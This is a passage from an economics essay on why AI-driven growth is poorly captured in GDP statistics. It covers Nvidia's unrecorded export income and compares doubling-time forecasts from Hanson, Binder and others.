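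Most of this growth doesn't appear in national GDP, because firms mainly buy AI services to make other things. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the quality gains had passed fully into final products, real US GDP growth would have been about two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. They present these figures as upper bounds and don't claim that official figures are far off today. They expect a closer link between this growth and GDP if AI begins to replace workers generally, because the price of AI would then depend more on human wages than on the cost of last year's AI.

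The island resembles Hanson's em economy, but its accounts treat digital workers differently from either approach in the earlier section on upkeep. The workers' output counts as their own, but electricity is an import and reduces the island's GDP. If the island spent everything it earned on power, it would have no GDP unless it also invested in new models.

American statisticians couldn't yet produce such accounts. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the bureau's tables have no product category solely for AI, though they are detailed enough to have three for powered circular saw blades. The government also collects no separate prices for AI products. New surveys could fix both problems, but would take many years.

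### The missing income from Nvidia's chips

A more ordinary error affects the investment side of the accounts. American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year, but has added little to measured GDP. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that much of the equipment is imported and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

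Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that this is only part of the story. Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese company $10,000 to make a chip it has designed in the United States. It sells the chip to a foreign server maker for $40,000, and an American data center buys it inside a server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, so GDP should rise by

50,000 (investment) + 30,000 (export) − 50,000 (import) = $30,000.

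But the chip never crosses the American border before Nvidia sells it, so customs records show no export. The US government counts the chip as investment, subtracts its full value as an import, and records nothing for Nvidia's contribution. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave that contribution out as well, so it is missing from world GDP.

Epoch AI estimates that this lowers measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with an official rate of 1.5% in the latest quarter it covers. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the gap could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028. The BEA confirmed the analysis. Nvidia's income appears in gross domestic income, which adds wages, profits and taxes instead of spending. But that measure has other errors and gets less attention.

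The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* notes that American accounts count machinery, including servers, as investment. An alternative explanation from Goldman Sachs, whose analysts argued that a chip counts only when somebody buys a final product such as a laptop, therefore can't explain why data centers add so little to GDP. Fortune (2025) reported that argument along with Goldman's estimate that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it unrecorded.

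Statisticians know how to account for Nvidia's missing income. Under international guidelines, they should already record such sales as exports. But the string quartets in Trammell's example would lower GDP growth even if every figure were accurate.

### Which doublings can be compared

Binder's growth rates avoid most of these difficulties. In an economy growing at the von Neumann rate, every industry grows equally fast, so average growth is the same whatever weight each industry gets. If all outputs double in 14 months, so does real GDP. This makes his figures directly comparable with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots and Shulman's for a machine economy.

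This doesn't hold for the first years after automation, when the output of machine tools grows much faster than that of energy or housing. Total output then has no single doubling time, and comparing particular products makes more sense, as Binder does with energy.

Hanson's monthly doubling is also well defined, however unlikely it may be. If most output is upkeep for copies who all want the same things and earn the same subsistence income, twice the output means twice as many ems living in the same way. A population of identical copies comes much closer to meeting Trammell's conditions than any human society. Statisticians would have to count ems as persons, but they wouldn't have to compare the value of new goods, such as smartphones, with that of old ones, such as rice.

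Hanson's use of history is harder to defend on these grounds. Output grew mostly through population under farming but has grown largely through new kinds of goods under industry. Dividing one era's growth rate by the other's treats them as the same kind of growth, which is another reason to give little weight to the rate he extrapolates for the next era. An em economy that mainly made more ems would resemble farming more than industry.

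Forecasts from one-good models can be compared. Hanson's 18-month doubling time, Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% a year and Trammell and Korinek's 20% a year all describe output that owners could either consume or invest. None translates directly into official GDP, which would grow more slowly if machines became cheap and took a small share of spending. Jones and Tonetti have a substantive disagreement with Binder about how soon machines will do every task. The number of robots or the supply of electricity would show sooner and more clearly than GDP who was right.

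The quality-adjusted growth of AI services is the least comparable figure. Its doubling time of ten or eleven weeks is close to Hanson's, but it measures growth in the test performance that customers can buy, and most of that growth comes from falling prices. It doesn't mean that the economy's machines, or the goods people enjoy, could double as quickly.

GDP comparisons become less meaningful for human owners each time their income doubles. Someone whose income rises from $20,000 to $40,000 buys more of familiar things, and GDP measures the gain fairly well. After ten doublings, she might spend most of her income on things that don't exist yet, and whether GDP showed her to be "a thousand times richer" would depend on the order in which those things arrived. A forecast of how many houses, hours of care or years of healthy life she could have would be more useful to her.
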